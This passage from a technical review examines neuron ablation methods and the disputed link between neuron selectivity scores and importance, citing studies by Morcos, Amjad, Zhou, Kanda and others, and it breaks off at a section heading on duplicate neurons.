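Cumulative ablation has a drawback of its own, which is that it measures the importance of sets. If the experimenter has already ablated a set $S$, the further loss from neuron $j$ is

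$$A_{-S} - A_{-(S \cup \{j\})},$$

and this depends on what $S$ contains. A neuron with a duplicate costs nothing if it goes first and a great deal if it goes second. Exact duplicates also have equal scores, so they sit next to each other in the ranking. Ablation from the top removes both early, whereas ablation from the bottom keeps both until late and may sacrifice a neuron with no duplicate to do so. A steep drop at step 40 therefore doesn't show that the fortieth neuron is especially important.

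Neither method lets the network adapt through retraining, which can undo most of the damage. Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the feature maps from either of the two most sensitive layers of VGG-19, a large convolutional network, and then retrained it. After one pass through the training data, its top-5 accuracy (the share of images with the true class among the five most probable) was within 1 percentage point of the original. Ablation without retraining therefore shows which neurons the current network relies on, but a retrained network might manage without them.

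### Which constant to use

Fixing a neuron's output at a constant is equivalent to deleting the neuron and adjusting the biases of the next layer. Let $a_p$ be the activations in one layer, $w_{pk}$ the weight from neuron $p$ to neuron $k$ in the next layer, and $b_k$ the bias of neuron $k$. If the experimenter replaces $a_j$ with the constant $c$, the weighted sum of neuron $k$ becomes

$$z_k = \underbrace{(b_k + w_{jk}\, c)}_{\text{new bias}} + \sum_{p \neq j} w_{pk}\, a_p.$$

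Fixing the output of neuron $j$ at a constant $c$ is equivalent to removing the neuron and adding $w_{jk}c$ to the bias of each neuron $k$ in the next layer. If $c = 0$, the biases don't change. If $c$ is the neuron's mean activation, each neuron in the next layer keeps the same average weighted sum over the data, but its average output can still change because the activation function is nonlinear.

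For example, a neuron with inputs of 0.5 and 0.8, weights of 2 and −1, and a bias of 0.1 has a sum of 0.3. Suppose the second input comes from a neuron whose mean activation is 0.6. Ablating that neuron to zero raises the sum to 1.1. Ablating it to its mean changes the bias from 0.1 to −0.5 and gives a sum of 0.5.

Zero and the mean are the most common constants, and neither always does less damage. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, Morcos and colleagues found that ablating to zero did significantly less damage than ablating to the mean, so they used zero throughout. They computed a separate mean for each position in a feature map, which amounts to shifting the bias by a different amount at each position.

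Amjad and colleagues could not reproduce this result in general. Setting a removed neuron's output to zero was clearly better than setting it to its mean in their ReLU networks trained with dropout on MNIST and FashionMNIST, especially in the second hidden layer. With L2 regularization, the mean sometimes preserved more accuracy. The outcome also depended on the activation function and the order in which neurons were removed. They chose zero because the two values gave similar results in the first layer, zero was usually better in the second, and using it made their results comparable with those of Morcos and colleagues.

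The dropout result may arise because dropout sets neurons to zero throughout training, so the later layers learn to cope with zeros. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models compensate for ablated parts, notes that zero is typically an unfamiliar value for networks trained without a procedure like dropout. Zero may also be a better replacement than the mean when neurons fire rarely. If a ReLU neuron outputs 1 for an eighth of the images and 0 for the rest, zero matches its output for seven images in eight, whereas the mean of 0.125 matches it for none. The mean's error on those seven is small for one neuron, but it could add up across a hundred neurons ablated at once.

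The constant matters because ablation can do two kinds of harm, which Li and Janson (2024) call deletion and spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Deletion removes information that the later layers were using, and only this harm reflects what the component contributed. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so that the network treats the input as a different one or produces a combination of activations that did not occur in training.

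To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least harm. Let $g(c)$ be the expected loss with the component fixed at $c$, and let $c^*$ be the value that minimizes it. If the experimenter instead draws a random replacement $R$ that is independent of the input, the expected loss is an average of $g$ over the possible draws, so

$$\mathbb{E}[g(R)] \geq g(c^*).$$

This covers replacing a component's activation with zero, with its mean, or with its value on another, randomly chosen input, which is called resampling. *The Hydra Effect* describes resampling as probably the most principled of the usual options, because every replacement is a value the network produces. By the inequality, though, its average loss can never be lower than that of the best constant.

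Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2-small, an early language model, using sentences in which it has to supply the right name. For the median component, the best constant added 11 percent as much loss as zero ablation and 33 percent as much as mean ablation. Zero ablation therefore overstated the typical component's importance about ninefold. It also did worse than mean ablation, the reverse of what Morcos and colleagues had found. The components were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, so the ratios may not apply to single neurons in an image classifier.

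The constant that replaces an activation can affect the ranking as well as the size of the losses. Li and Janson also measured importance by swapping in activations from a nearly identical sentence with different names. The correlation between the resulting ranking and the ranking from a constant was 0.91 for the best constant, 0.83 for the mean and 0.59 for zero. A conclusion about an indicator is safer if it holds for at least two constants. Li and Subramani repeated their zero-ablation experiments with the mean and reached the same conclusions.

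Some experimenters remove a neuron by setting its activation to zero, whereas Meyes and colleagues set its incoming weights to zero in a network without biases. Both methods make a ReLU neuron output 0, but a sigmoid neuron whose incoming weights and bias are all zero outputs 0.5, so the next layer receives a different constant.

### Overall accuracy can hide damage to one class

The last choice is what to measure after the ablation. If $\Delta_y$ is the loss of accuracy on class $y$ and all $C$ classes are equally frequent, the overall loss is the average

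$$A - A_{-j} = \frac{1}{C} \sum_y \Delta_y.$$

Removing a neuron that matters to only one class can therefore lower overall accuracy by at most $1/C$, even if the network stops recognizing that class entirely. This is 10 percentage points with ten classes, 0.27 with 365 and 0.1 with 1,000. Measuring importance by overall accuracy is biased against highly selective neurons, and the bias grows with the number of classes.

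In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) made this point in reply to Morcos and colleagues. They trained AlexNet and ResNet18 convolutional networks on ImageNet (1,000 object classes) and Places (365 scene classes). They then ablated one neuron (here, a feature map) at a time and measured accuracy for each class on held-out images.

One neuron in the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places responded to beds. Ablating it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 points on bedrooms. Ablating a neuron that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half the neurons in the same layer, ablation lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, but ablating any single neuron in the three layers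 examined lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point.

The worst of 365 classes will show a sizeable loss partly by chance, particularly with only 200 test images per class. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by rotating the layer's coordinates at random, so that each new direction mixed many neurons, and ablating those directions instead. The worst class generally lost less than when they ablated real neurons. The search for a worst class was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

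The bed neuron also shows that selectivity for an object differs from class selectivity. Beds appear in several kinds of scene, so a perfect bed detector could have only a moderate selectivity index. The index still helps predict which class will be hurt most by ablating a neuron. Zhou and colleagues computed it for every class, not just the strongest, and trained a simple model to make this prediction from the values. On neurons from two networks that were not in its training data, the model's prediction was correct 38 percent of the time, with 365 possible classes.

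They also ablated neurons in groups, at each step choosing the one whose removal hurt a given class most. Removing five neurons lowered accuracy on the class by 28 percent on average, and removing ten lowered it by over 40 percent, while removing random neurons made almost no difference. This shows that a class can depend on a handful of neurons, but it doesn't test selectivity, because they chose the neurons by the damage each removal caused.

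Choosing the neurons whose removal does the most damage, then measuring that damage on the same images, would exaggerate it. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, avoided this by ranking the neurons on training images and measuring the damage on held-out ones. They used VGG-16, another convolutional network, and removed neurons from its last convolutional layer, which has 512. The table gives their results for the class "ski resort".

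| Neurons removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" (%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| 20 most important for the class | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 492 least important for the class | 77.7 | 2.1 |

The ski resort accuracies come from a two-way test, ski resort or not, in which guessing gets 50 percent. Twenty neurons were thus necessary and nearly sufficient for this class, although removing them hardly affected the network as a whole. The pattern held across the 365 classes, where removing each class's 20 most important neurons left an average accuracy of 53.0 percent.

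Zhou and colleagues used a simpler measure, the share of a class's images that the network gets right, but it ignores false positives. A damaged network that labeled every image "ski resort" would score 100 percent on ski resorts by this measure, but only 50 percent on the two-way test.

This may explain some of the surprising gains from ablation. When Meyes and colleagues ablated one neuron in their small MNIST network, accuracy on fives rose by 5.7 points while overall accuracy fell by 25.4 points. They suggest that the trained network had misclassified a few fives in exchange for getting many other digits right. The damaged network may also simply have classified more images as fives.

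Their network contained both general and class-specific neurons. The most important neuron in the first hidden layer was a general one. Removing it lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points, and accuracy on 1, 4, 7 and 9 by more than 80 points each. Removing a class-specific neuron lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points, mostly because the network stopped recognizing ones. This is close to the largest drop that errors on ones alone could cause, since ones make up 11.35 percent of the MNIST test set. Removing four of the 20 neurons individually made little difference, including one whose removal lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Meyes and colleagues labelled the neurons by the effect of removing them and did not compute a selectivity score, so the results show that both kinds exist but not that an indicator could have distinguished them.

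### Two ablation experiments from 2026

Both of these experiments carry the method over to much larger networks, with scores that differ from the indicators used on image classifiers.

Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, studied an audio model that had learned from unlabelled sound. It has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each, and a simple classifier on top assigns its outputs to classes. They looked for class-specific neurons using an entropy, but not neuron entropy. For each class $c$, let $P_c$ be the share of its recordings for which the neuron's activation is positive. Dividing by the sum over classes gives $\tilde P_c = P_c / \sum_{c'} P_{c'}$, and the score is

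$$-\sum_c \tilde P_c \log \tilde P_c.$$

This measures how evenly the neuron's firing is spread over the classes, so a low value means high selectivity. A neuron that fires for every example of one class and for nothing else scores 0. A neuron that fires for a random half of the examples in each of ten classes scores the maximum, 3.32 bits, while its neuron entropy is 1 bit.

The score is conceptually closest to the selectivity index. Like the index, it can rate a rarely firing neuron as highly specific, because multiplying all the $P_c$ by the same factor leaves the score unchanged. Kawamura and colleagues dealt with this by excluding the least active neurons and then keeping only those that fired most often for their class.

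On a collection of music in ten genres, 26 of the selected neurons were common to classical and jazz. Kawamura and colleagues set these neurons to zero and report that accuracy improved on country and pop. Setting 26 random neurons to zero had no effect. The intact model had classified classical and jazz perfectly, and they mention no loss on either. These neurons evidently affect the classification, but the experiment doesn't show that recognizing classical or jazz depends on them.

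A second test, on emotions in speech, gave a clearer result. Ablating 22 neurons common to anger and happiness lowered accuracy on both and changed it only slightly for the other emotions. Ablating random neurons had smaller effects, scattered across the classes.

*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* describes an ablation in Qwen3-1.7B that used no class labels. It defines a neuron's impact on a text as the absolute value of the neuron's weighted sum. The researchers compared three ways of choosing 28 neurons to ablate, about 0.006 percent of the total, and measured average accuracy on six benchmarks. The intact model scored 60.6 percent.

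| How the 28 neurons were chosen | Accuracy after ablation (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest difference in impact between target texts and random texts | 42.8 | −17.8 |
| Highest average impact | 60.3 | −0.3 |
| At random, one per layer | 60.5 | −0.1 |

The target texts were 10,000 examples from HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. The difference in impact resembles the numerator of the selectivity index, with "target text" and "random text" in place of classes. But it isn't divided by the sum of the means, which favors neurons with large activations. Average impact is less similar to any of the indicators, since a neuron with a large but constant output would rank high on it even though its entropy is zero and ablating it to its mean would change nothing.

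The result shows that a difference between two kinds of input can pick out important neurons where activity alone does not. These neurons seem to matter to the model's work in general, so the result doesn't show that they specialize in the target. Removing them lowered accuracy by 14.0 points on HellaSwag, the target, but by 34.3 points on TriviaQA, a benchmark of factual questions, and by at least 11.9 points on each of the other four benchmarks. The random set is a fair control only if its neurons are spread over the layers in a similar way to the selected ones.

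A stricter test of specialization is to select neurons separately for several tasks, then measure how ablating each set affects every task. Li and Subramani did this with six tasks and five language models, choosing neurons by their estimated effect on the correct answer. Ablating the neurons chosen for a task reduced performance on it far more than ablating those chosen for another task. When they chose attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks in the same way, the gap shrank to between 0.7 and 5.4 points, depending on how they estimated the effect.

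## Comparing neurons across the whole network and within one layer

Morcos et al. and Amjad et al. reached different conclusions about whether a neuron's scores on these measures indicate what it contributes to the classifier, partly because they compared different sets of neurons. A ranking of the whole network puts first-layer and last-layer neurons on one scale, although typical scores differ a lot between layers.

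### Selectivity and importance in three networks

Morcos and colleagues tested three networks. The smallest was a fully connected network for MNIST with two hidden layers of 128 neurons each. The second was an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 with 2,816 feature maps. The third was ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network for ImageNet in which skip connections carry signals past groups of layers. All three used ReLU, and the two convolutional networks also used batch normalization.

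They ablated one neuron at a time by setting it to zero and recorded how much the test loss rose. They compared this rise with the neuron's selectivity index using Spearman's rank correlation, which is +1 if both measures put the neurons in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. The correlation was 0.095 on MNIST. In a single network of 256 neurons, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in eight. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so ablating the more selective feature maps tended to do less harm. On ImageNet, ablating highly selective feature maps was no more harmful than ablating unselective ones.

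Mutual information gave similar but less consistent results. It was somewhat related to importance in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network, but was generally a poor predictor. Morcos and colleagues also compared the selectivity index with the sum of the absolute values of a filter's weights, which pruning researchers had found to predict the effect of removing a feature map. The two were uncorrelated on ImageNet and negatively correlated on CIFAR-10, which is indirect evidence but agrees with the ablations.

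### Scores rise with depth while importance falls

In both convolutional networks, Morcos and colleagues found that selectivity increases with depth. Amjad and colleagues found the same trend in fully connected networks. On MNIST, neuron entropy, class information and KL selectivity were all higher in the second hidden layer than in the first, whatever the activation function or regularizer. On FashionMNIST, entropy and class information were also higher in the second layer in every case. On CIFAR-10, the trend was weak, with a small rise from the second hidden layer to the fourth, possibly because many neurons in these layers were inactive.

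Their explanation is that early neurons respond to general features, such as a stroke or an edge, which occur in many classes, so one feature alone does little to identify the class. Later neurons combine several of these features into patterns typical of one class or a few, so each later neuron is informative by itself.

Importance, by contrast, decreases with depth. In all three of Morcos and colleagues' networks, ablations in early layers did more harm than ablations in later ones. Amjad and colleagues saw the same pattern when they removed 80 of a layer's 100 neurons at random. On MNIST with dropout, removing neurons from the first layer left accuracy 28.9 points lower than removing them from the second. On FashionMNIST with L2 regularization, the gap was 23.2 points.

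Layer width may contribute to the gaps in the CIFAR-10 convolutional network, which has 64 feature maps in its first layer and 512 in its last. It can't explain the gaps in Amjad and colleagues' networks, whose two hidden layers were equally wide.

### The same networks ranked in two ways

Amjad and colleagues trained five fully connected architectures. One MNIST network and one FashionMNIST network each had two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and a smaller FashionMNIST network had two layers of 20. One CIFAR-10 network had hidden layers of 250, 500, 250 and 500 neurons, and the other narrowed from 1,000 neurons to 250. They trained each architecture with both ReLU and sigmoid activations, and with four regularization settings: none, L2, dropout, and dropout plus batch normalization.

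They first ranked the neurons of both hidden layers together, as Morcos and colleagues had done, and then ranked each layer separately. The table gives some of their results for ReLU networks. The last column is the accuracy after removing the listed neurons minus the accuracy after removing the same number of neurons at random.

| Neurons ranked | Dataset and regularizer | Neurons removed | Difference from random (points) |
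|---|---|---|---|
| Both layers together | MNIST, L2 | 101 with the lowest entropy | −0.2 |
| Both layers together | MNIST, dropout | 101 with the lowest entropy | −51.2 |
| Both layers together | FashionMNIST, dropout | 125 with the lowest KL selectivity | +0.3 |
| First layer only | MNIST, dropout | 80 with the lowest class information | +21.9 |
| First layer only | MNIST, dropout | 80 with the highest class information | −47.4 |
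| First layer only | FashionMNIST, L2 | 80 with the lowest KL selectivity | +15.2 |
| First layer only | FashionMNIST, L2 | 80 with the highest KL selectivity | −30.7 |

Across the whole network, removing low-scoring neurons was no better than removing neurons at random, and in one case it was far worse. Within the first layer, however, removing low-scoring neurons preserved accuracy, while removing high-scoring ones severely reduced it.

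These differences were also very consistent. For four of the five large ones, Amjad and colleagues report a p-value of 7.55 × 10⁻¹⁰, the smallest that their Wilcoxon signed-rank test can give for 50 pairs under the usual approximation. This value occurs only if the difference has the same sign in all 50 networks.

In the MNIST networks trained with dropout, nearly all the low-scoring neurons were in the first layer. The loss of 51.2 points occurred because removing the 101 lowest-scoring neurons removed almost all of that layer, and a network without a working first layer can classify no better than chance. Removing 101 neurons at random would leave about half of each layer in place. The result therefore doesn't show that a low-scoring neuron matters more than a higher-scoring neuron in the same layer.

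### Where the ranking within a layer fails

The scores did not predict importance in the second hidden layer of the MNIST networks, where the order of removal made no difference. Removing the 50 lowest-ranked neurons, half the layer, had almost no effect on accuracy. Amjad and colleagues attribute this to neurons that duplicate one another.

On FashionMNIST with L2 regularization, class information also indicated which neurons mattered in the second layer, but KL selectivity did so only partly. In the preprint, Amjad and colleagues report that removing the neurons with the highest KL selectivity severely harmed classification, but that removing those with the lowest was also worse than removing neurons at random. In the journal version, they describe a positive relationship for this setting without mentioning the exception. One possible reason for the exception is that a neuron separating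 five classes from the other five has a lower KL selectivity than a detector for a single class, but removing it affects all ten classes.

The small FashionMNIST network trained with dropout showed the opposite of the expected result in its first layer. Removing neurons with low KL selectivity did more harm than removing neurons at random, and removing neurons with high KL selectivity did less. Amjad and colleagues suggest that with only 20 neurons in a layer, each early neuron has to help with several classes rather than specialize. The same network trained with L2 regularization showed a weak relationship in the expected direction.

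Results differed most between layers on CIFAR-10. In the first hidden layer of the network with layers of 250, 500, 250 and 500 neurons, trained with L2 regularization, class information and KL selectivity did not predict importance. Removing either neurons with high scores or neurons with low scores was worse than removing neurons at random. Amjad and colleagues suspect that these neurons carry most of their class information jointly, which scores for single neurons can't measure. Entropy, however, was positively related to importance in this layer.

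The third hidden layer of the same network gave the clearest result in the study. About 70 of its 250 neurons were active and had positive scores. Removing these neurons left the network unable to classify, while removing the rest had a negligible effect.

This result is a weak test of the indicators. Removing dead neurons never reduces accuracy, and any score that is zero for dead neurons and positive for active ones would have found the same 70. Even a count of how often each neuron fires would have done so. The result shows that the scores can separate active neurons from dead ones, but not that they can rank the active ones.

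The fourth layer provides a better test because more of its neurons were in use. The 100 highest-ranked of its 500 neurons were enough for full accuracy, but the network kept working until about 250 neurons were removed. The top 100 were therefore sufficient but not necessary, since neurons further down the ranking could replace them.

### How pooling layers can reverse a correlation

Amjad and colleagues describe their disagreement with Morcos and colleagues as an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. An invented network with three neurons in each of two layers shows how this can happen:

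| Layer | Class information (bits) | Accuracy lost when ablated (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.5 |

Within each layer, the neuron with more class information is always the more important one, so the rank correlation is +1. For all six neurons together, the ranks by class information are 1 to 6 and the ranks by accuracy loss are 4, 5, 6, 1, 2 and 3. Each pair of ranks differs by 3, so the squared differences add up to 54, and Spearman's formula gives

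$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 54}{6\,(6^2 - 1)} = -0.54.$$

The negative sign comes entirely from the difference between the layers. Layer 2 has the higher scores, and layer 1 has the larger losses.

This works in the same way for larger layers. Suppose that each layer has $n$ neurons, that every neuron in layer 2 outscores every neuron in layer 1, and that every neuron in layer 1 is more important than every neuron in layer 2. If the rank correlations within the two layers average $\rho_w$, the pooled correlation is

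$$\rho = \frac{(n^2 - 1)\,\rho_w - 3n^2}{4n^2 - 1} \approx \frac{\rho_w - 3}{4},$$

where the approximation holds for large $n$. A perfect relationship within each layer gives a pooled correlation of about −0.5, no relationship gives −0.75, and a perfectly reversed one gives −1. The pooled figure is always clearly negative, even if the score ranks the neurons in each layer perfectly. Real layers overlap, so the effect is weaker in practice, but the pooled correlation still depends on depth as well as on the neurons' scores.

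The pooled correlation is still the right one for some purposes, such as choosing neurons to delete from anywhere in the network, where it matters that a low score often just means the neuron is in an early layer. But it does not show that class information in a neuron is worthless or harmful.

### Pooling does not explain everything

When Morcos and colleagues looked at each layer separately, the correlations between selectivity and importance did not turn positive, so pooling neurons across layers does not fully explain the negative correlation. In the CIFAR-10 network, most of the negative correlation came from within the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship between selectivity and importance.

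The explanation fits the MNIST network of Morcos and colleagues better, at least for mutual information. Amjad and colleagues read the plot of mutual information against importance for that network as showing a negative relationship, and their own MNIST networks had both of the opposing trends that could produce one. For the selectivity index, the pooled correlation on MNIST was slightly positive, so there was no reversal to explain, although pooling may have weakened the correlation. Morcos and colleagues published layer-by-layer results only for their two convolutional networks, not for the MNIST network, which is the one most like those of Amjad and colleagues.

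The two groups' CIFAR-10 results are also closer than their conclusions suggest, because neither group found that selective neurons in the earliest layers were especially important. In the later layers, Amjad and colleagues found a strong positive relationship, while Morcos and colleagues found none. Idle neurons may explain part of this difference, since they have low scores and no importance, which raises the correlation. Amjad and colleagues observed that batch normalization, which Morcos and colleagues used, left more neurons active in the deeper layers of CIFAR-10 networks.

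Other researchers have also found negative relationships within a single layer. Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, removed neurons one at a time from AlexNet and VGG-19. In the first fully connected layer, the rank correlation between selectivity and the increase in loss was −0.43 for AlexNet and −0.32 for VGG-19. In the second, the correlations were only −0.09 and −0.10. They were also negative in all but three of the convolutional layers.

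The effects behind these correlations are tiny. Removing the median neuron in AlexNet's first fully connected layer raised the loss by 0.05 percent. Kanda and colleagues also measured the effects on the five best-recognized images of each class, where a network has the most room for error. But each of these layers has 4,096 neurons, so even the weak correlations are statistically significant.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, used cumulative ablation on ten copies of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They ranked the neurons separately in each of the network's four blocks of layers. Removing the most selective neurons first did less harm than removing neurons at random in the first three blocks, but more harm in the last block.

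A block contains several layers, so this experiment doesn't completely rule out pooling. But in the second block, the result was still negative even though the layers had roughly equal average selectivity by the end of training, so differences in average selectivity between layers can hardly be the cause there. Ranadive and colleagues did not remove the least selective neurons first, so their experiment does not test whether the most selective ones would be enough alone.

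### Other differences between the experiments

The table summarizes the four studies that compared neurons within a layer or block. For Amjad and colleagues, it covers the ReLU networks without batch normalization.

| Study | Type of layer | Ablation | Batch normalization | Score | Relationship with importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morcos and colleagues | Convolutional | Single | Yes | Selectivity index | Negative in early layers, none in later ones |
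| Kanda and colleagues | Fully connected | Single | No | Selectivity index | Negative |
| Ranadive and colleagues | Convolutional | Cumulative | Yes | Selectivity index | Negative in three blocks, positive in the last |
| Amjad and colleagues | Fully connected | Cumulative | No | Class information, KL selectivity | Positive in most layers |

Neither convolution nor batch normalization can be the only reason for the negative results, because Kanda and colleagues found them in fully connected layers of networks without batch normalization. Single ablation isn't the only reason either, since Ranadive and colleagues ablated cumulatively. Each of these factors could still contribute, but only batch normalization has been tested in a direct comparison. Amjad and colleagues found that the relationship largely disappeared in networks trained with it.

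The three studies with negative results all used the selectivity index, which Amjad and colleagues did not. The choice of measure may matter because the index, unlike class information, can be high for neurons that almost never fire. Removing such neurons changes almost nothing, so in a layer with many of them, importance will tend to correlate negatively with the index but more positively with class information.

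Kanda and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They also scored each neuron by its sparseness, which measures how few images it responds to, regardless of their class. In the first fully connected layer, sparseness had an even stronger negative correlation with importance than selectivity did, at −0.51 for AlexNet and −0.41 for VGG-19. The selectivity index may therefore have predicted low importance largely because selective neurons are active on few images. However, this can't fully explain the dispute, because Morcos and colleagues found that mutual information was a poor predictor too.

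The method of ablation also seems to matter. When Kanda and colleagues removed many neurons at once, accuracy was highest if both selective and unselective neurons remained. Selective neurons thus contributed something that had not shown up when neurons were removed one at a time. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that relying on single-neuron ablation could explain the conflicting results in this literature.

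Amjad and colleagues used cumulative ablation throughout, and their result changed when they ranked neurons within a layer instead of across the network. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) misstates this comparison by saying that they confirmed the earlier result for single ablation and found selectivity mildly beneficial under cumulative ablation.

The result also depends on how researchers measure importance. Across the neurons of an AlexNet trained on scenes, Zhou and colleagues found that ablating more selective neurons reduced overall accuracy less, but reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class more. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) describes a significant but weak relationship in the same direction for the worst-hit class. The correlation had a magnitude of only about 0.22 because some highly selective neurons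 were critical for one class while many others were unimportant.

Kanda and colleagues examined 597 AlexNet neurons that had above-average selectivity and whose removal lowered the total loss. Removing one of these neurons typically raised the loss on its preferred class and lowered it on the other 999. The lower loss on the other classes follows almost automatically from how they picked the neurons, but the higher loss on the preferred class does not.

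Two experiments from 2026 compare neurons within a layer using different scores. Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026), in *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, scored whole subsets of neurons without using class labels. They reduced each neuron's output to its sign, so that every input produced a pattern $\phi$ across the layer, and recorded how often each pattern occurred. For a candidate subset, they then estimated these frequencies from the kept neurons alone, dividing the probability of each partial pattern evenly among the full patterns that match it. The score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true frequencies $p$ and the estimated ones $\bar p$:

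$$S = \sum_\phi p(\phi) \log \frac{p(\phi)}{\bar p(\phi)}.$$

They kept the subset with the lowest $S$. On MNIST and on an artificial two-class task, the network predicted more accurately with these neurons than with random subsets of the same size, especially when few neurons remained. The statistics of a layer's activations can therefore be used to choose which neurons to keep, even without labels. But $S$ scores a subset as a whole, so the result doesn't show that ranking neurons by their individual entropies would work as well.

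*Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* compares neuron rankings in a vision transformer that reconstructs radar images. The researchers restored neurons to their noise-free values and measured how much of the lost reconstruction quality returned. Restoring 64 neurons in the first feed-forward layer recovered 44.7 percent of the lost quality when they chose neurons by a gradient-based estimate of each one's effect on the output, 29.1 percent when they chose the neurons whose activations the noise changed most, and at most 5.1 percent when they chose neurons at random.

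In deeper layers, restoring the neurons ranked highest by the gradient-based method recovered 18.8 percent, while restoring an equal number ranked highest by selectivity for the noise made the reconstruction slightly worse. These neurons were selective for a type of noise, not for a class, but this is another case in which selective neurons were not the important ones, even with depth held constant.

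## ReLU, other activation functions and batch normalization

The clearest evidence in favour of the indicators comes from fully connected ReLU networks without batch normalization. Amjad and colleagues also trained the same architectures with sigmoid neurons, and the link between a neuron's scores and its importance was very weak on all three datasets, even within a single layer. They call the sigmoid results inconclusive and limit the positive finding to ReLU in the abstract of the journal version.

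### Results for sigmoid neurons

The preprint illustrates the sigmoid results with accuracy curves for six layers:

| Dataset | Regularizer | Hidden layers | Ablated neurons set to |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | L2 | 1 and 2 | Mean |
| MNIST | Dropout | 1 and 2 | Zero |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 3 and 4 | Mean |

Neuron entropy, class information and KL selectivity did not seem to indicate which neurons mattered in any of these layers. Amjad and colleagues judged this from the shape of the curves, so a small effect could still exist.

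Amjad and colleagues were more optimistic in an earlier version of the preprint, concluding that class information was a good indicator in the shallow layer and KL selectivity in the deep one. They had tested only one kind of network, a sigmoid network for MNIST with two layers of 100 neurons and L2 regularization, and averaged the results over 20 copies. The later version doesn't discuss the change. Its MNIST curves come from networks trained with dropout and ablated to zero, whereas the earlier ones used L2 and ablation to the mean. This may explain the different conclusions. In any case, the positive sigmoid result did not extend to other datasets.

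### Neurons whose output never changes

Nobody has established why the activation function matters. The explanations that follow are hypotheses, and existing experiments already count against some of them.

One hypothesis is that dead neurons make ReLU rankings look better than they are. A ReLU neuron that never fires scores zero on every indicator, and setting its output to zero changes nothing, so the ranking correctly places it at the bottom. If half of a layer's 100 neurons are dead and the scores of the other 50 are unrelated to importance, removing the 50 lowest scorers has no effect, removing 50 neurons at random takes out about 25 live ones, and removing the 50 highest scorers takes out every live one. The three curves then fall in the expected order, even though the scores only separate live neurons from dead ones.

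Dead neurons probably explain much of the result in the third CIFAR-10 layer, where only about 70 neurons were active. But they can't explain why class information indicated which neurons mattered in the second layer of the FashionMNIST networks with L2 regularization. Amjad and colleagues ruled out large numbers of inactive neurons in that layer because the scores there were high.

A sigmoid neuron has no such natural off state. If it is stuck at 0.95 for every image, its entropy, class information and KL selectivity are all zero, just like a dead ReLU neuron's. But if its weight to a neuron in the next layer is 2, ablating it to zero lowers that neuron's sum by 1.9. A sum of 1 becomes −0.9, and the next neuron's output drops from 0.73 to 0.29. A sigmoid neuron stuck at 0.05 has the same scores, but ablating it with the same weight shifts the sum by only 0.1. The scores therefore can't be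 used to distinguish harmless zero ablations from damaging ones.

The earlier version of the preprint provides some evidence that these shifts matter. In its sigmoid networks, ablating neurons to the mean preserved significantly more accuracy than ablating them to zero, both in random order and in order of increasing class information.

Still, the shifts can't be the main reason for the weak link, because the FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 curves come from networks in which ablation set neurons to their mean. For a stuck neuron, this replaces 0.95 with 0.95 and has no effect. If many sigmoid neurons had been stuck, the bottom of the ranking would necessarily have been correct under mean ablation, as it is for dead ReLU neurons under zero ablation. No link appeared, which suggests that few neurons were truly constant. The shifts remain a possible explanation for the MNIST curves.

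### Detail that on/off counts miss

The coarse on/off count is another possible explanation, but it should have hurt the ReLU results more than the sigmoid results. It gives an always-on neuron zero entropy even if the size of its output carries information. An always-on ReLU neuron can output any positive value, whereas the output of a sigmoid neuron that stays above 0.5 can vary by less than 0.5.

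On FashionMNIST with L2 regularization, Amjad and colleagues also scored the sigmoid neurons with two or three bits instead of one, and got nearly the same accuracy curves within each layer. The arbitrary threshold at 0.5 is therefore unlikely to have hidden a strong relationship, at least in those networks.

On/off counts also ignore the size of a neuron's response. Suppose a sigmoid neuron has an input sum of 0.1 for half of the classes and −0.1 for the rest. It outputs 0.525 or 0.475, and its class information is 1 bit. Multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 100 changes the outputs to almost exactly 1 and 0. This makes its effect on the next layer about 20 times as large, but its class information is still 1 bit. ReLU neurons have the same problem, so this doesn't explain why they did better either.

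Entropy measured more finely does depend on the size of the weights, and the effect differs between activation functions. Gabrié, Manoel and colleagues (2018), in *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks*, computed the entropy of whole layers in untrained networks with 1,000 neurons per layer. They scaled up the random weights and compared ReLU with hardtanh, a version of tanh made of straight lines. With hardtanh, entropy rose to a maximum and then fell, because large sums push more and more outputs to −1 or 1. With ReLU, it only rose. This difference is relevant to the dispute over compression in tanh and ReLU networks. It also means that a single neuron in a tanh network could have low entropy, measured with fine bins, because its weights are large, even if it strongly affects the next layer.

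### Neurons that learn the same thing

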